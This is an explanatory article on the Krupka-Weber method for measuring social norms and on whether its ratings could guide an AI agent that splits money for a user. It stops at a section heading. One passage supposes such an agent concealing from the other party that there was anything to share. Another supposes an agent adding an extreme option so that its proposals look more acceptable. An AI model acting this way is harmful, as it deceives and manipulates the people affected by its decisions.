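# Using the Krupka-Weber Task to Measure How People Think an AI Agent Should Divide Resources for Them

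## Dividing money, delegating the decision, and what counts as a social norm

The Krupka-Weber task is a method from experimental economics for measuring which actions a group of people considers socially acceptable in a given situation. Krupka and Weber (2013) introduced it in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* to explain why people share money more readily in some settings than in others. The question of what is acceptable also arises when people let software divide money for them. Suppose Ana lets her AI agent decide how to split a restaurant bill or a joint bonus between her and Ben. Many divisions are possible, some of them favour Ana, and someone has to decide which are acceptable. Ratings from a Krupka-Weber task are one possible way to decide, and Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, have already collected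 such ratings for language models that divide money on a person's behalf. Whether the ratings are suitable for this purpose depends on what they measure and how far they agree with what people would choose for themselves.

People have begun to let agents handle their money. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases for the user and have been included in a $20-a-month subscription since 2 December 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, finds products, goes through the checkout and pays once the user has approved the total (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

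Dots purchases also need the user's approval for now, but Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, writes that OpenAI eventually wants the agents to have more control. Requiring approval doesn't solve Ana's problem, because the agent still has to propose a split for her to approve. Buying a television is not the same as dividing money with a friend, but haggling over a price does divide a gain between two people, and Meta also advertises that Muse can "negotiate on their behalf" (quoted by Ortutay, 2026, in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

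Splitting a restaurant bill involves choosing a rule as well as doing the sums. In November 2026 the payment app Venmo introduced a tool for splitting restaurant bills (*Venmo Rolls Out New Feature To Split Restaurant Bills*, Daily Voice, 2026). The user photographs the receipt and assigns each item to whoever ordered it, and the app works out what everyone owes, including tax and tip. A user who picks this tool has already decided that people should pay for what they ate rather than split the bill equally, which is also a respectable rule. An agent told to "sort out the bill with Ben" has to make that choice itself.

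### Two games with 10 units

Economists study choices like this with two games that involve only two people and a sum of money, which we will take to be 10 units.

In the dictator game, one person (the dictator) divides the 10 units between herself and a recipient, who must accept the division. In whole units she has eleven options, from 10/0, where she keeps everything, to 0/10. If she cares only about her own money, she picks 10/0, since the recipient can't punish her. Most people in experiments still give something. Niszczota and Antoniou attribute this to a norm of equal division, which people find psychologically uncomfortable to break. They also note that the norm has exceptions. For example, a dictator who had to work for the money may feel that the recipient deserves less of it.

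The ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, adds a veto. A proposer suggests a division of the 10 units, which takes effect only if a responder accepts it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept even 1 unit, since it is better than nothing, and would be indifferent to an offer of 0. A purely selfish proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9.

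Real responders often reject offers they consider unfair, even when this loses them money. Someone who rejects an 8/2 division gives up 2 units to deny the proposer 8. Even a selfish proposer therefore has a reason to offer more than 1. This makes ultimatum offers hard to interpret, because a 5/5 proposal may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection. Recipients in the dictator game can't reject the division, which is why Niszczota and Antoniou describe the game as a pure measure of prosociality, meaning concern for others.

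"Pure" may be a bit strong, because a dictator might give either because she wants the recipient to have the money or because she thinks giving is socially appropriate, and her choice looks the same either way. Economists have modeled both motives. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure social norms, cite evidence from Carpenter and Robbett that both matter, with some people caring more about the outcome and others more about complying with the norm. Ana's agent needs information about how much she cares about Ben if she gives out of concern for him, but if she gives because it is socially appropriate, the agent needs information about what counts as appropriate, and Ana may not be the best source for that.

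An agent can take any of the active roles on a person's behalf, whether dividing the money as a dictator would, making an offer, or deciding whether to accept one. The person it acts for is the *principal*, here Ana. In the ordinary dictator game, the same person chooses the division and keeps what is left, but when Ana delegates, the agent chooses and she keeps the money.

A *stakeholder* is anyone whose payoff depends on the division, so Ana and Ben are both stakeholders. A *spectator* rates the division but neither gains nor loses by it. These labels come from *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014), which collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and disinterested third parties. Ratings might differ between these groups because Ana, Ben and a stranger might disagree about which divisions are acceptable.

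### Four questions about one split

Take a single division, 6/4, in which the person who divides keeps 6 units and the other gets 4. Is that all right? The question can mean at least four different things. Here they are, with answers from an invented respondent called Clara, who imagines herself as the dictator:

- *What would I do?* Clara would go for 6/4. She could use the extra unit, and it feels like a small liberty to take.
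- *What do I think is right?* 5/5. Neither player did anything to earn the money, so by her own lights 6/4 is wrong, if only mildly.
- *What do I think others consider right?* Clara reckons that most people prefer 5/5 but would let 6/4 pass, and that they would start to object at 7/3.
- *What do people usually do?* She expects most dictators to keep 7 or more, so to her 6/4 looks rather generous.

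Clara would choose a 6/4 split. She disapproves of it, but she believes other people would tolerate it and thinks it is more generous than what people usually do. These attitudes are consistent with one another. Suppose an agent has to divide 10 units for her. If it copies what she would do, it keeps 6 for her. If it follows her own view of what is right, it keeps 5. If it takes as much as she thinks others will tolerate, it also keeps 6, but this policy would give a different result from copying her if she became greedier or other people became stricter. If it imitates what she thinks people usually do, it keeps 7 or more.

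Watching people divide money does not distinguish the four. An observer who sees a 6/4 split cannot tell whether the dictator thought it was right, thought others would accept it, or took the extra unit and felt bad about it. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, argue on similar grounds that economists should measure norms directly, because doing so adds to what they can learn from behaviour alone.

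### Kinds of norm

What Clara would do is a choice, not a norm. Her own view of what is right, whatever others think, is a *personal norm*. What people usually do is a *descriptive norm*. An *injunctive norm* is a shared view of what people ought to do, which the Krupka-Weber task is meant to capture. Charness and colleagues define injunctive norms as "commonly believed standards for behavior among members of a social group", always relative to a given situation.

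The difference between a personal and an injunctive norm is less clear than it looks. If everyone in an office privately thinks bonuses should be split 5/5, but nobody has ever mentioned it, most of the definitions that Charness and colleagues collect would suggest that the office has no norm, because they require people to know that they share the standard. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri objects that appealing to "shared understandings" still doesn't distinguish a norm from a widespread private opinion. On her account, as the review describes it, a rule is a norm for a group when people know that it applies to the situation and prefer to follow it provided that enough others follow it and enough others expect them to, perhaps with penalties for those who don't.

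Bicchieri's condition ties the injunctive norm to the descriptive one. If Ana splits equally only because she believes that others do so and expect it of her, then learning that everyone else keeps 7 would weaken her reason to give Ben 5. Other economists, including Krupka and Weber, assume that people value compliance for its own sake and will give up money for it. On their view, learning what others keep need not weaken Ana's reason much, so long as people still agree on what one ought to do.

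A group can also recognise more than one standard at a time. When people split a restaurant bill, for example, "everyone pays the same" and "everyone pays for their own" can both be seen as the norm. Researchers can unintentionally favour one standard through the wording of a question. Charness and colleagues warn that the word "fair" may lead people to think of equity (shares in proportion to what each person put in) even when they know that equality would be just as legitimate. Asking what is "appropriate", or what someone "should" do, may bring a different standard to mind.

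### Orders of belief

Beliefs about norms also have different levels. A *first-order belief* is about the action itself, such as "6/4 is wrong." A *second-order belief* is about other people's first-order beliefs, such as "most people think 6/4 is acceptable." Beliefs above the second order, such as "most people expect others to find 6/4 acceptable," are *higher-order beliefs*. Clara's personal norm is a first-order belief, and her guess about what others consider right is a second-order belief.

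Everyone in a group can be wrong about what the others think, which social scientists call *pluralistic ignorance*. Imagine ten colleagues, eight of whom privately think that 6/4 is fine when one person did more of the work, while all ten believe that the others would object. A poll asking for their own opinions would favour 6/4, but a poll asking what their colleagues think would not. If they all act on their beliefs about each other, they all split 5/5 and never discover the mistake. Now suppose an agent in that office keeps 6 for a principal who did more of the work. Most of the colleagues would privately accept this split. But the recipient would think the principal was breaking the rules, which would harm the principal even though the recipient is mistaken about what the group thinks.

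Charness and colleagues point out that personal views and the group's norm can differ without any such mistake. An employee may know what the company expects and disagree with it. If a norm consists of what people in a group believe the others approve of, her private opinion is little or no evidence about the norm.

One practical advantage of second-order beliefs is that researchers can check them. If Clara guesses what other people say, a researcher can ask those people, compare their answers with her guess, and pay her if she is right. The researcher can't mark her own opinion that 6/4 is wrong as correct or incorrect.

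In the Krupka-Weber task, participants read a description of a decision, such as a dictator game with 10 units, and rate every available action on a four-step scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus when their rating matches the most common rating among the other participants. A participant who privately disapproves of a 6/4 split earns nothing for saying so unless most others report the same, so she does better to report what she thinks the group will say. Krupka and Weber assume that the shared norm is the answer that stands out when people try to match one another, and they use the average rating of each split to estimate that norm.

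## The 2013 experiment that introduced the method

Krupka and Weber ran two experiments with separate groups of people. In the first, 199 people rated the options in a dictator game that they never played. In the second, 106 people who knew nothing about the ratings played the game as dictators for real money. The separation matters because someone who first rates 10/0 as very inappropriate and then has to divide $10 may give more just to be consistent. Her rating would then predict a choice it had helped cause.

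### What the raters did

The raters came from the participant pools of Carnegie Mellon University and the universities of Pittsburgh and Michigan, and received $7 for showing up. Krupka and Weber printed the Pittsburgh instructions in a 2008 working paper. A session went like this:

1. The raters practised on an example. "Individual A" finds a wallet in a coffee shop and can take it, ask people nearby whether it is theirs, leave it where it is, or give it to the manager. The raters saw how to mark each option on the scale.
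2. The experimenter explained the bonus before anyone rated a real situation.
3. The raters read a description of a dictator game in which A divides $10 with B, a stranger. Neither will ever learn who the other is.
4. Below the description was a table with one row for each of the eleven possible actions, showing what A and B would end up with. The raters put one cross in each row. Between the two extremes of the scale were "somewhat socially inappropriate" and "somewhat socially appropriate".
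5. They did the same for four or five other variants of the game.
6. The experimenter drew one situation at random, then one action from it, and worked out its most common rating in that session (the *modal rating*). The bonus for matching it was $5 in Pittsburgh and $10 in Michigan.

Any row might be drawn for payment, so raters have a reason to think about all of them. For example, the draw might pick "give $2", which 51% of the people who rated this game called somewhat inappropriate and 35% called very inappropriate. In a typical session, raters who chose "somewhat inappropriate" would then win the bonus, and everyone else would receive $7.

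The scale has no midpoint such as "neither appropriate nor inappropriate" because raters could match each other by all picking it, without thinking about norms. Game theorists call an answer that stands out in this way a *focal point*, and Krupka and Weber didn't want the midpoint to become one that competed with the norm. Four options were a compromise, since with fewer, raters couldn't express degrees of appropriateness, and with many more, matching might become so hard that raters would look for some other way to coordinate. One drawback of omitting the midpoint is that a rater who thinks most people are indifferent to an action can't report that.

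The instructions define socially appropriate behaviour as what most people agree is "correct" or "ethical", and add that someone might be angry at A for choosing an inappropriate action. They also tell raters to "answer as truthfully as possible, based on your opinions", which is hard to reconcile with a bonus for guessing other people's answers. A rater who took that sentence literally would report her personal norm.

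### From four answers to one number

Krupka and Weber turned the crosses into numbers by scoring the four answers −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, then averaged the scores for each action. They chose these values because they are simple and evenly spaced. Even spacing assumes that the step from "very inappropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate" is the same size as the step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate", but the raters' answers provide no evidence for this.

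Take the action of giving away all $10. Of the 107 people who rated it in the ordinary dictator game, 26% called it very inappropriate, 13% somewhat inappropriate, 18% somewhat appropriate and 43% very appropriate. The mean is

0.26 × (−1) + 0.13 × (−1/3) + 0.18 × (1/3) + 0.43 × 1 ≈ 0.19.

The published figure is 0.18, and the small difference comes from rounding in the percentages.

More than two thirds of the raters chose one of the two extremes for giving away all $10. The most common answer was "very appropriate" and the second most common was "very inappropriate". Few raters mildly approved, although the mean of 0.18 could suggest that they did. Keeping $6 and giving $4 has a similar mean, 0.14, but about nine in ten raters chose one of the two mild answers. From "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate", the percentages were 3, 30, 61 and 7. An agent given only the means would treat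 the two splits as about equally acceptable. If Ana's agent keeps $6 for her, few people will feel strongly either way, but if it gives everything to Ben, a quarter of the raters would call that very inappropriate.

Raters disagree steadily more as the dictator gives away more than half. As the amount given rises from $6 to $10, the share of raters who answered "very appropriate" stays at around 40%, while the share who answered "very inappropriate" climbs from 0% to 26%. The mean rating therefore falls because a growing minority objects. Krupka and Weber suggest that people may find it inappropriate to be too generous, as with a gift that is too expensive.

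Krupka and Weber also repeated their main analysis with medians instead of means and got similar results, so averaging the ratings has little effect on their conclusions. A reader could still mistake a single mean for a consensus. Charness and colleagues report that recent work has moved towards asking people about the whole distribution of opinions, which shows how uncertain those people are about the norm.

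### Giving and taking

About half of the raters saw a taking version of the game, which Krupka and Weber call the "bully" game. Both players start with $5, and A can give B up to $5 or take up to $5 from him. In the ordinary, giving version, A starts with $10 and B with nothing. A can reach the same eleven divisions in both versions, but through different actions.

| Final split (A/B) | Giving version | Mean rating | Taking version | Mean rating |
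|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | give $0 | −0.80 | take $5 | −0.90 |
| 9/1 | give $1 | −0.64 | take $4 | −0.83 |
| 8/2 | give $2 | −0.44 | take $3 | −0.67 |
| 7/3 | give $3 | −0.16 | take $2 | −0.38 |
| 6/4 | give $4 | 0.14 | take $1 | −0.09 |
| 5/5 | give $5 | 0.87 | do nothing | 0.93 |
| 4/6 | give $6 | 0.57 | give $1 | 0.48 |
| 3/7 | give $7 | 0.42 | give $2 | 0.31 |
| 2/8 | give $8 | 0.32 | give $3 | 0.20 |
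| 1/9 | give $9 | 0.22 | give $4 | 0.10 |
| 0/10 | give $10 | 0.18 | give $5 | 0.04 |

The equal split has the highest rating in both versions and 10/0 has the lowest. From 9/1 to 6/4, raters judged taking more harshly than giving, even though each player ends up with the same amount in both versions. All four differences are significant at the 1% level. The difference at 10/0 is smaller and only marginally significant, perhaps because the rating in the giving version is already near the bottom of the scale. From 5/5 downwards, the two columns don't differ reliably. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) later found the same give/take difference in an online sample of Americans.

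Most raters (61%) called the 6/4 split somewhat appropriate in the giving version, but the most common answer in the taking version (46%) was somewhat inappropriate.

This matters for Ana's agent because the same split can come about either way. If she and Ben earn a joint bonus of 10 units, the agent could leave Ana with 6 and Ben with 4 in two ways. If Ana receives the whole bonus and the agent sends Ben 4, it looks like giving. If each receives 5 and the agent then moves 1 from Ben to Ana, it looks like taking. To use the ratings, an agent has to know who held the money at the start as well as who ends up with it.

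### Why the norm is a whole profile

Under Krupka and Weber's definition, a norm assigns every available action a number N between −1 and 1, according to how appropriate people collectively judge the action to be. The full set of these numbers is the appropriateness profile, and each column of mean ratings in the table is one such profile. People often use "norm" more narrowly, to mean a single action such as "split it equally" or "tip 20%". On that narrower definition, the two versions of the game have the same norm, since 5/5 is rated highest in both, and there is no reason to expect dictators to behave differently between them.

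Krupka and Weber use punctuality as an everyday example. Arriving on time is always the best thing to do, but arriving five minutes late is a much smaller offence when you are meeting friends in a bar than when you are going to a funeral. Someone who knew only that the norm is "be on time" would miss this difference, and would probably also mispredict how many people arrive late.

To get from a profile to a prediction about behaviour, Krupka and Weber assume that a person weighs appropriateness against money. In the version they estimate, the value of an action a is

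u(a) = βπ(a) + γN(a).

Here π(a) is the money the dictator keeps, N(a) is the mean rating of the action, β is how much she cares about a dollar, and γ is how much she cares about appropriateness. She keeps everything if γ is zero and always splits equally if γ is very large.

A dictator who chooses 9/1 over 5/5 gains $4 in either version. That choice lowers the rating of her action by 1.51 in the giving version (from 0.87 to −0.64) and by 1.76 in the taking version (from 0.93 to −0.83). Someone who cares moderately about norms may therefore accept the extra $4 in the giving version but turn it down in the taking version. The same reasoning applies to every split that favours the dictator, so more people should choose the equal split in the taking version.

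For a dictator who has already decided to keep more than half, going from 6/4 to 10/0 lowers the appropriateness rating by 0.94 in the giving version but by only 0.81 in the taking version. So among people who don't split equally, more should keep everything in the taking version. Together, the two predictions imply that more people in that version will choose 5/5 or 10/0, and fewer will choose a split in between.

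### What 106 dictators did

Krupka and Weber tested this on students who stayed behind after large lectures, mostly in science and mathematics, at Carnegie Mellon. In the giving version, each dictator had an envelope with ten $1 bills and received an empty one for the other person. In the taking version, each envelope held five. The dictators went into the hallway one at a time, moved bills between the envelopes however they liked, dropped the other person's envelope into a sealed box and left. Neither the recipients nor the experimenters could find out who had given what, so dictators could not have given money to avoid retaliation or protect their reputations.

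On average, the dictators left the recipient $2.46 in the giving version and $3.11 in the taking version. Excluding the nine people who gave more than half, 8 of 48 dictators (17%) chose the equal split in the giving version and 18 of 49 (37%) in the taking version. These results fit the first prediction well.

The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. Of those who left the recipient less than $5, 16 of 40 (40%) kept everything in the giving version, compared with 16 of 31 (52%) in the taking version. Krupka and Weber report this difference as significant (p = 0.03) in a regression that controls for class size and allows for similarities within each session. A plain comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.33, so the result depends heavily on those adjustments. The same comparison for the equal split gives about 0.03, so that result looks solid with or without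 the adjustments. The number of people who gave something but less than half also fell as predicted, from 24 of 52 in the giving version to 15 of 54 in the taking version.

### Putting a price on appropriateness

The next step was to estimate how much these dictators cared about money and about appropriateness. Krupka and Weber used conditional logit, a statistical model of how people choose from a list. It takes the value u of each action and converts it into a probability:

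P(a) = exp(u(a)) / the sum of exp(u) over all eleven actions.

Actions with a higher value are more likely, but no action is certain or impossible. Using each action's payoff and the raters' scores for it, Krupka and Weber found the values of β and γ that make the 106 dictators' actual choices most likely. These were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858, both clearly above zero.

The ratio of these numbers is easier to interpret than either number alone, because it gives a value in dollars. Moving from a very inappropriate action (N = −1) to a very appropriate one (N = 1) raises N by 2, which adds 2γ to the value of the action, while each dollar adds β. The estimates therefore imply that a dictator would give up 2γ/β = 3.716/0.656, or about $5.66, to act very appropriately instead of very inappropriately.

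In both games, one point of N is worth half of $5.66, or $2.83. In the giving version, moving from 10/0 to 5/5 raises the rating by 1.67, which is worth $4.73. That is slightly less than the $5 the move costs, so the formula ranks 10/0 above 5/5. In the taking version, the same move raises the rating by 1.83, which is worth $5.18, so 5/5 ranks above 10/0. The small difference in ratings is enough to reverse the ranking because the formula values the two options almost equally.

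With the published ratings and weights, the formula gives the following percentages for each version, next to what the dictators did:

| What the dictator left for the recipient | Giving: formula | Giving: actual | Taking: formula | Taking: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

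The formula correctly predicts the direction of the changes but underestimates their size. This may be partly because it uses the same β and γ for everyone. A real group probably includes some people who care a lot about norms and some who hardly care, and their choices would cluster at 5/5 and 10/0 more than the formula predicts.

This is also a fairly easy test, because Krupka and Weber fitted the weights to the same choices that the formula then reproduces. Two further checks are more reassuring. When Krupka and Weber allowed the weight on appropriateness to differ between the two versions, they found no significant difference, so the dictators seem to have cared about norms equally in both. Huffman and colleagues later fitted the formula to the same 106 dictators' choices using ratings they collected online in 2024. It fitted about as well as with the original ratings, so the result does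 not depend on one group of raters.

### Leaving the game unseen, and other earlier experiments

The other variants the raters saw came from earlier economics experiments whose results were hard to explain if people care only about who gets how much. Krupka and Weber could therefore compare the new ratings with choices that other dictators had made years before.

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, let dictators avoid the game. A dictator who opted out received $10, and the other person received nothing and never learned that there had been a game. Opting out divided the money the same way as playing and giving $0. Yet a majority opted out, and average giving fell by about half. Lazear and colleagues conclude that some people share reluctantly, giving when they play the game but preferring to avoid it.

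Raters judged opting out far less harshly than keeping everything. Its mean rating was −0.07, compared with −0.80 for giving nothing in the ordinary game and −0.82 for choosing to play and then giving nothing. Opting out pays $5 more than an equal split and scores about 0.94 points lower. That drop is worth about $2.66 at the earlier price, so the extra money outweighs the lower rating. When Krupka and Weber estimated the price again from the 183 dictators in this experiment, they got $5.68, almost exactly what they had found with their own dictators.

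Raters again disagreed more than the mean of −0.07 suggests. The most common answer was "somewhat inappropriate", but many raters chose each of the others. Because the penalty for opting out is low, an agent that tried to maximise Ana's money and her appropriateness ratings together would have an incentive to keep Ben from finding out that there was anything to share. Ben certainly wouldn't want this, and it is far from clear that Ana would.

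The economist John List had studied a $5 dictator game, including a version in which the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient. Adding this option made people less generous, and far fewer of them shared equally. The ratings suggest this was because keeping the whole $5 seemed more acceptable when taking was possible. It scored −0.75 when the dictator could only give, but −0.26 when she could also take money, even though its effect on the recipient was the same. Ratings of an action therefore depend partly on the other options, so adding an outrageous option to an agent's menu might make its other proposals seem more acceptable.

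In another experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang let dictators choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When the dictators knew that the first option left the recipient with $1 and the second with $5, 74% chose the second. In a different treatment, they didn't know which option was better for the recipient but could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these dictators, 44% didn't click, and nearly all of those who didn't took the $6.

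In their 2008 working paper, Krupka and Weber give the ratings for this game from the 115 people who had taken part by then. Knowingly taking $6 and leaving the recipient $1 scored −0.66. Taking $6 without looking scored 0.19, the same as taking $5 without looking. Not looking removed most of the blame, although a dictator who cared about the recipient could have clicked the button for free. Someone who tells an agent to divide the money and never checks the result is in a somewhat similar position, but these raters judged only people who made the choice themselves.

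### Ratings and actual giving

The ratings predict how behaviour changes from one situation to another, but they poorly predict what most dictators choose. In the giving version, 83% of raters called the equal split very appropriate, but only 8 of the 52 dictators chose it. Twice as many kept everything, which 82% of raters called very inappropriate. Altogether, 40 dictators gave less than half. The average gift was $2.46, and the mean ratings for giving $2 and giving $3 were both negative.

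Krupka and Weber treat this gap as evidence that the method measures what they intended, rather than what raters would do themselves or expect others to do. If raters were reporting either of those, almost all of them must have thought that they or others would split equally, which is not how people behave. This argument isn't conclusive, since raters could be badly wrong about other people's behaviour. But Krupka and Weber also cite a study of two other games, in which Krupka, Leider and Jiang asked for both appropriateness ratings and guesses about what others had done. The guesses were not the main influence on the ratings.

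On their account, dictators know that 5/5 is the most appropriate split, but many keep more because they also want the money. An agent that picked the top-rated action would therefore split equally for Ana in both versions of the game, while an agent that copied the average dictator in the giving version would keep about 7.5 of 10 units for her. Another option is to try to estimate Ana's own β and γ and have the agent make the trade-off as she would. The published weights can't replace those estimates, because they describe the average of 106 mostly male students at one university.

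The weights also depend on how much money is involved. In List's $5 game, people would give up an estimated $2.67 to act very appropriately instead of very inappropriately, less than half the estimate for the $10 games. When Krupka and Weber used the weights from the $10 games to predict choices in $5 games, they generally predicted more fair behaviour than occurred. They expect much higher stakes would also require different weights.

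## What the bonus rewards, and whether it improves the answers

The bonus rewards only agreement with the other raters. The ratings therefore measure a norm only if raters use that norm to predict the others' answers.

### The best answer for a rater who disagrees

Suppose a rater called Ruth thinks that a 6/4 split is very inappropriate. She expects most other raters to call it somewhat appropriate, but she isn't certain, so she gives each of the four answers some chance of being the most common. With the $5 bonus that Krupka and Weber paid in Pittsburgh, these are her expected earnings if the experimenter draws this row for payment:

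| Ruth's answer | Chance that it is the most common | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate (her own view) | 2% | $0.10 |
| Somewhat inappropriate | 20% | $1.00 |
| Somewhat appropriate | 75% | $3.75 |
| Very appropriate | 3% | $0.15 |

Ruth does best to answer "somewhat appropriate". Giving her own view instead would cost her $3.65 on average. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because she gets either $5 or nothing and so wants the best chance of the $5. The bonus also doesn't depend on how many raters choose the most common answer. In the original experiment 61% of raters called this split somewhat appropriate, but they would have earned the same bonus if only 40% had, as long as every other answer was less popular.

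Some experimenters instead pay raters for matching one randomly chosen participant. Charness and colleagues consider this equivalent in theory and perhaps easier to explain. If Ruth knew the actual percentages of ratings for the 6/4 split (3, 30, 61 and 7, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate"), her expected bonuses under this rule would be $0.15, $1.50, $3.05 and $0.35. "Somewhat appropriate" is still her best answer, though the other answers now have some chance of earning the bonus.

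The $3.65 figure applies only if the 6/4 row is drawn. With five tables in Pittsburgh and eleven rows in this one, the chance of that was 1 in 55, so before the draw, Ruth would lose only about 7 cents on average by giving her own opinion. If she feels strongly about equal division, she may accept that loss. Charness and colleagues advise experimenters to make the bonus "large enough", but add that researchers have hardly studied how large that is.

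### Millions of ways to agree

If Ruth expected the others to say "very inappropriate", that would become her best answer too. Reporting the norm can be part of an *equilibrium*, a set of answers in which no rater could do better by changing only her own. But it is not a *dominant strategy*, because no answer is best whatever the others do.

The task has many equilibria. If all the raters give the same answer to a row, they all win the bonus and none can do better, whichever of the four answers they give. A table with eleven rows therefore has 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, ways for the raters to agree completely. In one of them, every rater reports the norm. In another, every rater calls keeping all $10 very appropriate and an equal split very inappropriate. Both pay the same, so raters have no financial reason to prefer the first.

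In the Krupka-Weber task, the correct answer depends on what the raters themselves say. Ruth is guessing what the others will say, and they are guessing what she and everyone else will say. If they were guessing what dictators actually did, the correct answer would exist before anyone guessed. Charness and colleagues note that the task may therefore lead raters to form higher-order beliefs, whereas researchers want their second-order beliefs about what most people approve of. They also mention a reply by Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, who argue that the instructions emphasize social norms so much that other people's approval is the most obvious basis for matching answers.

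Krupka and Weber expect the norm to be the focal point, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that shared culture and experience make some answers stand out. They set two conditions for the ratings to reveal a norm. People must broadly agree on how appropriate the actions are, and raters must rely on that agreement when they try to match one another. The first condition fails if the group has no norm, and the second fails if raters match on something else, such as whichever option is most noticeable.

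The first condition is weakest for very generous splits, on which the original raters disagreed more. In the giving version, an average of 67% of raters chose the most common answer for the six splits that leave the dictator with at least half, compared with 42% for the other five. Someone answering at random would choose it 25% of the time. If anything unrelated to the norm can sway raters, the effect should show up in their ratings of very generous splits.

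### Smileys as a distraction

*Focal-point distortion* occurs when raters match on something other than the norm. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tried to produce it. They attached a face to each of the four options, from a dark red frown for "very inappropriate" to a dark green smile for "very appropriate". In one version, they made the green smile slightly larger than the others.

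The first check was whether people would coordinate on the faces alone. Fifty people were offered $2 for picking the same face as most others, with no mention of norms, and 88% chose the enlarged green smile. In another group, which saw four faces of equal size, 78% still chose the green one. Participants' comments suggest that some associated the happy face with the money.

In the main experiment, 773 American online workers rated the splits in a $10 dictator game, with a $2 bonus for matching the most common rating. One group saw no faces, one saw equal faces and one saw the larger green smile. These are the percentages who answered "very appropriate":

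| Amount given to the recipient | No faces | Equal faces | Larger green smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| $4 | 14% | 12% | 12% |
| $5 | 86% | 81% | 80% |
| $8 | 38% | 54% | 53% |
| $10 | 37% | 53% | 52% |

For gifts of $0 to $5, the faces made no detectable difference. Hardly anyone rated keeping everything "very appropriate", even with a large green smile next to that answer. For gifts of $8 or more, the faces raised the share of "very appropriate" answers by 12 to 16 percentage points. The mean rating for giving everything away rose from about 0.05 without faces to about 0.31 with the larger smile. The faces seem to have swayed some raters only where there was no clear norm.

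This finding may not be reliable. In a second study, Fallucchi and Nosenzo (*Online Supplemental Material for the Paper “The Coordinating Power of Social Norms”*) replaced the faces with plain shapes. Raters saw either four circles, or three circles and a diamond. The diamond marked "very appropriate" for some raters and "very inappropriate" for others. Charness and colleagues report that the distortion did not appear again.

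The first result may have been a fluke, or raters may have taken a smiley beside "very appropriate" as encouragement to approve, which a diamond wouldn't convey. The equal-sized faces had about as much effect as the enlarged one, which fits the second explanation better than the idea that raters were looking for the odd one out.

Other researchers tested distractions that raters might meet in real life, such as a well-known law or information about what other people do. According to Charness and colleagues, these didn't distort the ratings either. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough added the neutral midpoint that Krupka and Weber had left out. They found no sign that raters used it to coordinate, and some evidence that raters chose it because they considered an action neutral.

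Focal-point distortion therefore looks like a minor risk, mostly for actions that people already disagree about. Ana's agent is more likely to consider a 6/4 split than giving Ben everything, and the smileys barely changed the ratings of 6/4.

### Paying some raters and not others

All the raters in the smiley experiment could earn the bonus, so their answers don't show what it adds. *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026) tested this in three studies with 5,114 people in the UK. Two compared paid with unpaid raters. Both groups were told to match the most common rating, so the comparison separates the effect of the money from the effect of asking people to match.

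In the first study, 1,105 people rated the behaviour in three short stories. The survey took about five minutes, and those in the paid group earned £1 for each rating that matched. Matching all three times paid the equivalent of £36 an hour, about three times the minimum wage, so these raters had much more reason to care about a single answer than Ruth did.

In the first story, a doctor ignores a beggar after reading an article that calls this "very socially appropriate". Fallucchi and colleagues included the phrase as a cue. If a bonus makes people use any cue that might help them coordinate, paid raters should have rated the doctor's behavior as more appropriate than unpaid raters did. The mean rating was 0.288 among paid raters and 0.279 among unpaid raters. This is a difference of 0.019 in *Cohen's d*, which divides the gap between two means by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers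 usually consider 0.2 small. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.099 to 0.136, so a large effect is unlikely. Because both groups read the phrase, this comparison can't show whether it influenced them, only that payment didn't noticeably increase its influence.

The second story tested whether a chance to earn money makes people more tolerant of profit-seeking. In it, a drug company raises the price of a drug after it turns out to help with a second condition. Raters who could earn money judged the company more harshly than those who could not, with a mean rating of −0.869 against −0.791 (d = −0.211).

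Fallucchi and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Before collecting the data, they registered a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, so they report no support for their hypothesis. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.0001. Payment apparently changed these ratings, though not in the direction that critics of the bonus feared. Perhaps it led some people to rely less on their own opinions and more on the answer they expected from others. The paid answers were also less spread out, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

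The third story, in which a student picks up a lost wallet in a coffee shop and walks out with it, tested raters' attention. Fallucchi and colleagues reversed the answer scale without warning, so that a careless rater might approve of the theft by mistake. They then asked what time the clock in the coffee shop had shown. 50% of the paid raters and 46% of the unpaid raters remembered, and the two groups' ratings of the theft hardly differed.

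Paid raters also spent 15 seconds longer on the survey, but their instructions were 104 words longer, which could easily explain it. Slightly more of them understood the task. None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest benefit of payment was a lower dropout rate, which Fallucchi and colleagues hadn't planned to test. Only 8 people dropped out of the paid group, compared with 30 from the unpaid group.

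Fallucchi and colleagues suggest that the effects were small because people who know the norm have little need to think harder, and thinking harder won't reveal it to those who don't. Earlier studies had similar results. Veselý compared paid and unpaid ratings for the ultimatum game, König-Kersting did so for the dictator game, and neither found a difference. Paying raters therefore usually changes little when they have no stake in the situation.

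### Pleasing the person who asks

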